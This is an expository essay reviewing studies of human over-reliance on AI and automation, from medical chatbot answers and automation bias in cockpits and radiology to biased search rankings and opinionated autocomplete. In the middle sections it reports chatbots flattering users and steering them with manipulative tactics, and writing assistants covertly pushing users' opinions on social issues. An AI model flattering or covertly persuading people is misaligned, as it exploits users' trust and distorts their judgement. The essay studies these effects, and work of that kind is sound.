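In medicine, researchers can compare how much people trust an answer with what physicians think of it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an MIT Media Lab study later published in *NEJM AI*, used 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. The researchers had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer each question. Four physicians then judged the accuracy of the AI answers, and their combined ratings put 56 percent in a high-accuracy group and 44 percent in a low-accuracy group. The researchers chose 30 answers from each group and 30 that doctors had written.

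In one experiment, 98 people each read ten of these and guessed who had written them. They were right 50 to 53 percent of the time, whichever group the answer came from, and felt about as confident when wrong as when right. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source:

| Rating | Doctors | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
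| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People rated the accurate AI answers significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. They also rated the inaccurate AI answers slightly higher than the doctors' on both, though not significantly. Comparing the two kinds of AI answer is a better way to measure discernment. People called 95 percent of the accurate ones valid and 87 percent of the inaccurate ones, a gap of 8 points, about as small as in the made-up example.

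The physicians' sorting may make people look slightly worse at judging the AI's answers than they were, because some of the low-accuracy answers they trusted may have been better than that label suggests. An answer could be put in the low-accuracy group because most of the physicians had answered "maybe", so not all of those answers were plainly wrong. The physicians who did the sorting also knew that AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source gave the AI's answers lower ratings.

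The participants also only imagined being patients. A person with a sick child might read more carefully or be more eager for reassurance. GPT-3 is long out of date, and newer models make fewer medical errors. This makes it more reasonable to trust them in general, but it doesn't help users recognise the errors that remain.

### What raises trust without raising accuracy

The doctors' answers on HealthTap read as if they were written in a hurry. One about taping fingers has missing apostrophes, misspelled words and an unclosed bracket, while the AI's version is tidy. Participants said they understood the AI answers better, whether or not these were accurate. The three kinds of answer didn't differ significantly in length, averaging 40 to 47 words, so people weren't simply favoring longer answers. Clearer writing is a plausible reason for the extra trust, but the researchers didn't vary clarity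 separately, so they can't show that it was the cause. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fluent language, an air of authority and a human-like presentation shaped people's trust in chatbots, often with little regard for accuracy.

Writing clearly about a medical condition used to require some knowledge of it, so readers could treat a clear explanation as modest evidence that the writer knew the subject. Clarity is weaker evidence now, because a language model writes just as clearly when it is wrong as when it is right.

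People can also prefer confident or tentative wording for reasons unrelated to whether the advice is right. Lee and See describe research in which people with dominant personalities preferred software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred phrases like "Perhaps you should do this".

Expressions of doubt could help people if they appeared mostly on wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot with 80 right answers adds "I'm not sure" to 15 of its 20 wrong answers and only 5 of its right ones. A user who rejects every answer with a warning and accepts the rest will accept 75 right answers and 5 wrong ones. That is about 94% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 69 points. If the chatbot adds the same words to every answer, they don't help the user decide which ones to reject. The user may accept fewer answers overall, or learn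 to ignore the phrase.

Automated advice can sound cautious without being reliable. In one exchange from the medical study, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under their skin. The doctor answered "No" and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The AI replied that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader could easily take that for a careful answer, though it leaves open a treatment that the doctor had ruled out.

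Flattery also raises trust. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which Myra Cheng of Stanford and her colleagues had more than 2,400 people talk to flattering or non-flattering chatbots. People trusted the flattering ones more and became more likely to rely on them again. The researchers also found that 11 models took the user's side 49 percent more often than human advisers did. In one case, a person had hung their rubbish from a tree after finding no bins in a park. The favourite human reply was to take it home, while GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up. In Lee and See's terms, people may be reading agreement as a sign of good purpose, when it shows only that the model tends to agree.

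Trust gained in these ways may make people easier to steer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. Those who reported more trust in AI afterwards tended to have followed more of the recommendations it steered them toward (r = 0.22) and to be less aware of manipulation (r = −0.33). The first correlation is weak, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in how often people complied. Because the researchers measured trust at the end, people may also have reported more trust partly because they had gone along with the chatbot.

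### Acting on personal advice

Many questions that people ask chatbots have no answer that can be checked. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied questions such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship, where the user treats the model as an all-knowing authority. In about 68,000 prompts from public collections, this kind of use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger people. They also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people had donated from their own histories. Many donors hadn't realised how often they used a chatbot this way and were unhappy when they saw the analysis. These users can't judge the chatbot by its results in the usual way, because they never find out how the other choice would have gone.

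The best evidence on whether people act on such advice comes from a British trial run by the UK AI Security Institute and the company Limbic. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for 2,302 people who had talked to GPT-4o. Participants spent 20 minutes discussing their choice of health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, everyone reported whether they had followed any advice from the conversation. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), on the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, summarises the August 2026 version, which has 6,474 participants and adds two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 75 and 79 percent of people with a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, depending on the instructions it had received.

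In the control group, 55.4 percent also said they had followed advice, although they had only chatted about their interests. The headline figure therefore partly reflects how readily people follow any suggestion, or say they have. The researchers relied on participants' own reports, and some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Luettgau and colleagues had told all participants that the advice came from an LLM and that they should treat it with caution. Every group received this notice, so we can't tell whether it reduced the share who followed the advice, but many clearly still did. In the first version of the trial, giving the model personal details about the participant raised that share from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice. The researchers see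 no sign of algorithm aversion in these results, and suggest that the models may seem like credible advisers because they are conversational and trained to be helpful.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. In the larger version of the trial, more than 65 percent acted on advice that software had rated as high-stakes, and about 64 percent did so when the problem was very serious. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. This concern is reasonable, but the trial can't show that people relied on the chatbot too much. A filter removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, and these made up only 0.33 percent of the total in the larger version. The trial therefore measured how often people follow mostly harmless advice, and hardly tested whether they would reject bad advice. If the advice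 was as sound for serious problems as for small ones, following it equally often could be appropriate.

Following the advice did little for people's well-being. In the larger version of the study, well-being rose right after the conversation, both in people who had discussed a personal problem and in those who had discussed a hobby, but was back to its earlier level two to three weeks later. In the first version, the people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right afterwards, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about something unpleasant.

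People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than people who didn't, even in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with their problems. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

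## Automation bias: accepting advice that is wrong

Trials with mostly harmless advice can't show what people do when the advice is wrong. Aviation psychologists have studied this since the 1990s by giving people an aid that is usually right and then making it fail. They found that automation bias is common even among people who know the aid can fail.

The researchers Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier separated omission errors from commission errors. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a tenant never finds a penalty clause that a chatbot left out of its summary of the lease. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when the tenant pays a cleaning fee that is in the summary but not in the lease.

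### Errors in a simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed numbers. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

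Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. A person can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which instructions are wrong. Commission errors were more common among students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. Each belief had a correlation of around 0.6 with the number of wrong instructions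 followed.

According to the 1999 paper's abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events the aid got wrong, but over all 100 events the aided students did better. The NASA report gives the average number of correct responses for the ordinary events and for the total, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
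|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 that the aid got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid gained students about 12.7 percentage points on each ordinary event and cost them about 51.6 on each event it got wrong. If p is the share of events that the aid gets wrong, the gain and the loss cancel out when

12.7 × (1 − p) = 51.6 × p

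which gives a p of about 0.20. In the experiment it was 0.12. So an aid like this one would be worth having until it was wrong about one time in five, if people went on treating it the same way as its errors became more common. They might not, but the calculation shows why a large number of automation errors is compatible with a useful aid.

### Looking without seeing

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, use attention to explain why people follow an instruction that a gauge on the same screen contradicts. Someone with several tasks can't watch everything, so it makes sense to give less attention to the part that a machine is handling. As long as the machine works, this does no harm, so the person checks a little less the next time. Noticing a failure pushes the person to check more. Checking less leads quite directly to omission errors, because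 the person isn't watching the gauge when it turns red.

Parasuraman and Manzey add that attention can fail even when people look in the right place. An operator may look at the gauge, as the procedure requires, and not take in what it shows. People can therefore make the same commission error by not consulting the evidence, by looking at it without processing it, or by understanding it but deciding that the system is more likely to be right. Experiments have found signs of all three.

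The difference matters for assigning blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the bias weak when users don't consult readily available contrary evidence, and strong when they follow the system despite being aware of such evidence. The paper links the weak form to negligence. An operator who looks at the contrary evidence but doesn't notice it fits neither description well. The chatbot equivalent might be a user who opens a cited source, sees a familiar logo and a plausible title, and closes it, which would look like checking in a record of clicks.

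People's accounts of what they checked aren't very reliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had pilots of aircraft with screen-based cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a British eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of those cancers they caught, fell from 71 percent without prompts to 39 percent with them. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that part of the problem was where they looked. The study can't establish how often this happens in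 a clinic, because it had only ten readers and a test set deliberately full of errors.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Expertise might be expected to protect people, because an expert has independent grounds for doubting a bad suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of images that the radiologists rated correctly:

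| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. In another of Mosier's studies, however, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

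The drops in the table measure how strongly the suggestions influenced the radiologists, but not how much harm the wrong ones did, because the experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones and had no readings without a suggestion. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have rated 60 percent of the images correctly, then 40 points of the drop were harm from wrong suggestions and the other 20 were help from correct ones.

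Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias is therefore probably the ordinary difficulty people have judging advice on questions they find hard.

Language models can give reasons for a diagnosis instead of just a number on a scale, so physicians have more to examine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in this kind of advice. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations,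 along with their usual reference works. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps proposed. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. Participants' top choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with planted errors.

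These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw good advice. If the planted errors did no damage outside their own cases, the adjusted loss averaged about 28 points across the three cases that contained them. Only about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so some physicians never saw the errors, and the loss among those who did was presumably larger. But no group worked without access to ChatGPT, so this trial has the same gap as the mammography experiment.

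### When the outcomes contradict the AI

In both of those experiments, nobody told the doctors how the cases turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants did see the outcomes. The 223 participants, recruited online, said they were practising doctors. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

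The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. The researchers defined effectiveness as the difference between those rates, so the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100 was 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 percent recovered either way, and the correct answer was 0. The physicians' average behaviour and judgements were:

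| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled barely sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The label shifted treatment decisions by more than 0.9 standard deviations in both experiments and shifted judgements of effectiveness by about 0.7. Psychologists would consider these fairly large effects.

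The physicians missed the error partly because their own treatment choices made the label look true. With the working drug and the treatment rates in the table, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the others, because they got the drug less often. A physician who counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right, and about five fictitious patients would have stayed ill because of the wrong label.

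To recognize that the labels were misleading, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label. With the useless drug, the average physician left about 19 of the "barely sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. Physicians had the information to make this comparison, but keeping track of four recovery rates while deciding about the next patient takes some effort.

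The AI caused only part of the error. People often credit a useless remedy when most patients would have got better without it, and physicians gave the useless drug 47 points even for patients whom the AI had called barely sensitive. The difference in ratings between the two labels better measures the AI's influence. Vinas and colleagues had also run the task with lay people in 2025, without attributing the classification to an AI, and found the same pattern.

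Physicians in the first experiment also rated how reliable the AI had been, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Those who rated it higher didn't follow its labels significantly more in their treatment decisions.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, they weren't told whether the AI had been tested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify fairly well how the physicians treated the first few patients. They justify less convincingly the physicians' answers after 60 patients, when they had the results and were asked how well the drug had worked.

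### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, extended this kind of experiment to ordinary people and chatbots. Their 1,372 participants answered puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could ask a chatbot, which hidden instructions made right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

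Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Access also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback on each puzzle changed overall performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny, letting it override both their first intuition and any slower reasoning.

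The comparison with unaided people makes this a better test of harm than the medical experiments and allows the same calculation as for the cockpit aid. The gain of 25 points when the chatbot is right and the loss of 15 when it is wrong cancel out if it is wrong on about 62 percent of puzzles, compared with 20 percent for the cockpit aid. The students in the cockpit could read a gauge almost perfectly without help, so a bad instruction could lower their accuracy a lot. Many people can't solve these puzzles alone, so a wrong chatbot often just replaces one wrong answer with another.

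That is also a reason to use the word "surrender" carefully, because relying sensibly on a chatbot that is better at such puzzles looks the same in the data as giving up on thinking. The rise in confidence after wrong answers is harder to defend. Someone who delegates sensibly should be about as confident as the chatbot is reliable, and these participants had no good way of knowing how reliable theirs was.

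### Planted errors and rare errors

Whether automation bias does harm overall depends on how often the system is wrong. Experiments exaggerate the total damage because their systems are wrong far more often than one that hospitals would keep using. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, and the planted ChatGPT errors affected three of six. If physicians lost 28 points on every case with bad advice, their average score would fall by 14 points if half the cases had bad advice, but by only 1.4 points if one in 20 did. Good advice on the other 19 cases could easily outweigh that loss.

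Experiments with many planted errors are likely to overstate the total harm from automation bias, but they probably understate how readily people accept a rare error. A physician who gets three bad recommendations in 75 minutes has three chances to become suspicious, and noticing one failure tends to change people's behaviour more than a run of good results does. Someone who has seen 200 sound answers in a row has little reason to check the next one and, on Parasuraman and Manzey's account, has also had 200 occasions to get out of the habit of checking.

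Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 participants to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 participants, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, though omission errors should show up there. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a smaller study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. By that estimate, automation bias lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, while AI support raised it by about 9 points overall.

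There is less evidence for the second half, about rare errors. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the heart traces that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10 percent of cases, patients then received drugs they didn't need. A quarter is well below the rates in the mammography experiment, but doctors can read a heart trace themselves, and many will have seen this mistake before. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot to an unfamiliar question has neither advantage.

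*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that checked doctors' real notes for signs of copying from the chatbot. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The trial didn't deliberately include wrong assessments, so it doesn't show how these doctors would respond to one.

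Professionals also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, an insignificant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Excessive deference does not explain why the physicians with access scored lower than GPT-4 alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten. It also found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an AI make errors within its expected range.

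Long use of an aid may worsen people's unaided performance, which would complicate comparisons of aided and unaided work. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the AI, 19 experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the fall. If the AI did cause it, comparing aided with unaided doctors afterwards would overstate the AI's benefit.

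### Training and accountability

The obvious remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 144 students in an experiment published in 2000 and described in Skitka's NASA report. The students flew the simulated flights alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told others that they must. They taught the rest about omission and commission errors, why people make them, and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

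Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who had to check instructions and 3.84 for those with the usual training, who could check but didn't have to. The lesson cut commission errors by about a third relative to the usual training. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member made a difference. Skitka reports only the errors, so students who had the lesson may also have ignored more of the correct instructions. It isn't clear whether they became better at recognising wrong instructions or just less willing to follow any.

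Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One likely reason is that nothing prompts people to remember the lesson when the aid gives no instruction, whereas a wrong instruction at least gives them something to be suspicious of. Chatbot users have the same problem when an answer leaves something out, and advice to "check what the AI tells you" doesn't address omissions.

People may learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from being told that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who met some wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting the aid's advice, though still not all of it. The participants who made commission errors, meaning that they followed wrong advice, tended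 to have checked least. Because the study was small, it is better evidence that such training increases checking than that it prevents wrong decisions.

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had far more instruction than the students in the cockpit experiment, and planted errors still misled them. A 20-hour course of this kind therefore doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped them resist it, but the trial can't show whether it did, because there was no untrained group for comparison. The course may also have helped them get more out of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial report, cites recent work that suggests larger benefits when physicians have AI-literacy training along with the model.

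Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that students made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots. Pilots already answer for the safety of a flight, so being accountable to an experimenter may add little. In a hiring task that BrainFacts describes, emphasising to users that the final decision was theirs didn't help either.

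Some of Mosier's pilots did report feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation. They double-checked it more often and made fewer errors than the others. But the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and the experiment hadn't produced the feeling. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to look at the gauges.

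## Noticing political slant in an assistant's help

The students in the cockpit experiments could have caught every wrong instruction by looking at a gauge or the map, but someone who suspects that a chatbot's account of a political question is one-sided has no similar way to check. Each statement may be true, so checking them one by one finds no errors and may lead a careful user to trust the account more. To notice the omitted arguments, the user would have to know them already or have a balanced answer for comparison, and people who ask a chatbot usually have neither.

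Users can also learn very little from a single answer about whether a chatbot is slanted. Suppose there are ten sound arguments about rent control, five on each side, and a chatbot with no slant picks four at random for a short reply. In 100 of the 210 possible selections, or nearly half, three arguments support one side and one supports the other. In about one in 20, all four support the same side. A user who calls every lopsided reply slanted will therefore raise many false alarms.

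A real slant becomes clear only over many answers. If each question has a conservative side, an honest chatbot of this kind would take at least three of its four arguments from that side on 26 percent of questions. It would do so on five questions in a row only about once in 800 tries. But few people ask a chatbot five political questions in one sitting, and fewer still know which arguments it could have used on each.

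People can perceive some slant when researchers ask them to look for it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes research in which users judged the political leaning of models' answers. The users saw a leftward slant by American standards and preferred more neutral answers.

### Search results in a biased order

Psychologists studied a similar problem with search engines before chatbots became common. A search engine can favour a candidate by putting pages that support her at the top of the results. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in 2015 with 4,556 people in the United States and India, in five experiments that *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* summarises. Biased rankings increased the number of undecided voters who favoured the promoted candidate by between 20 and 80 percent. An increase of 39 percent, for example, would turn 100 supporters into 139.

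In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, only 8.6 percent of participants recognised that the ranking was biased. Those who recognised it shifted even further towards the promoted candidate. They may have reasoned that a candidate whose pages come first probably has the better case. Or they may have read the results more closely, which would have made them more likely to notice the bias and also exposed them to more of the favourable pages. The researchers didn't choose who noticed, so the comparison can't show that noticing made people more vulnerable.

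Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether alerts would help. They ran three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries:

| Search results | Shift towards the promoted candidate |
|---|---|
| Biased order, no alert | 39.0% |
| Biased order, with an alert | 22.1% |
| Biased order, with a more detailed alert | 13.8% |
| Results alternating between the candidates | None |

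The simpler alert removed about 43 percent of the shift and the more detailed one about 65 percent. Only changing the order removed all of it. Epstein and colleagues compare that change to an equal-time rule, which requires broadcasters to offer rival candidates the same airtime.

People who saw an alert clicked on more of the lower-ranked results and spent more time on them. This probably explains part of the alert's success, because in a biased ranking those results favour the other candidate. A chatbot's reply has no lower-ranked results, so a user who sees a similar alert has to think of a question that will reveal what the reply left out, or look somewhere else.

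### Autocomplete with an opinion

An assistant that suggests how to finish a sentence gives people even less to compare, because its words continue their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested more text whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. For about half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the rest they made it argue that social media is bad.

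With a single hidden instruction at the start, the assistant tended to follow writers who argued strongly against the intended side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges then found that 86 percent of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good for society, and people whose assistant opposed it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. People with an assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any suggested words and took only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. Those who finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's side, but those who spent four to six minutes still leaned that way, so accepting text to finish sooner doesn't fully explain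 the effect. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of unaided writers.

The researchers then asked participants whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When the assistant argued for a participant's view, only 10 percent disagreed. When it argued against their view, 30 percent disagreed, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Most participants also credited the assistant with expertise, even when it contradicted them.

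Someone who found the assistant's suggestions reasonable but not balanced had no good way to answer that question as worded. The 10 and 30 percent figures may therefore understate how many people noticed that the assistant favoured one side.

### The hostile media effect

The difference between those two figures fits the hostile media effect, an older finding that people see bias most readily in content that opposes their own view. Vallone, Ross and Lepper described it in 1985, after showing pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports on a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side.

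There are two ways to explain why people notice opposing slant more often. Someone who dislikes social media knows the case against it and can tell when an assistant leaves that case out. This would be real discrimination, at least for slant in one direction. But people may also call unwelcome content biased whether or not it is, which is response bias. The Beirut study points towards response bias, since the same reports can't have favoured both sides. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody in it rated a balanced assistant.

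The gap between 10 and 30 percent may also be somewhat exaggerated. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before the task, to avoid committing them to an opinion. A participant whom the assistant had persuaded might remember having agreed with it all along, and would then count as someone whose assistant shared their view. Such people were probably among the least likely to notice a slant.

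If the effect does apply to AI assistants, a sycophantic chatbot's slant is particularly hard to notice because it favors whatever the user already thinks. A user who checks for bias by asking whether the answers seem unfair to their own side will not find any.

### Warnings about biased suggestions

Three years later, some of the same researchers tested whether warning people would reduce the influence of biased autocomplete. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues reported two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments in some detail.

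In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second used a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without it. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than those who wrote unaided.

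The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. If people had changed their minds only because they learned something new, reading the list should have changed them about as much. Williams-Ceci thinks the act of writing contributes, and Dolan reports several ways it might. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, or work out what they think from what they wrote. Writing with the assistant may also make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The experiments can't separate these explanations. Timing could matter too, since people read the list before they started writing but saw the suggestions while deciding what to say.

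Roughly 30 percent of people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They weren't randomly assigned to this group, because people chose what to accept. But in the 2023 experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them. So those who accepted nothing here probably favoured testing less from the start, which would hide part of the shift.

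In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, and fracking. The assistant now used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Opponents of the death penalty argue this, but the suggestion omits that the US Supreme Court has long held otherwise.

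Participants who wrote with the assistant held opinions closer to the side its suggestions supported than they had weeks earlier, while the opinions of those who wrote without it did not change. Roughly three quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them.

Warning some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and telling others immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The failure of the later notice suggests that people can't easily undo an influence once they have formed an opinion, much as viewers kept relying on a confession they knew was a deepfake.

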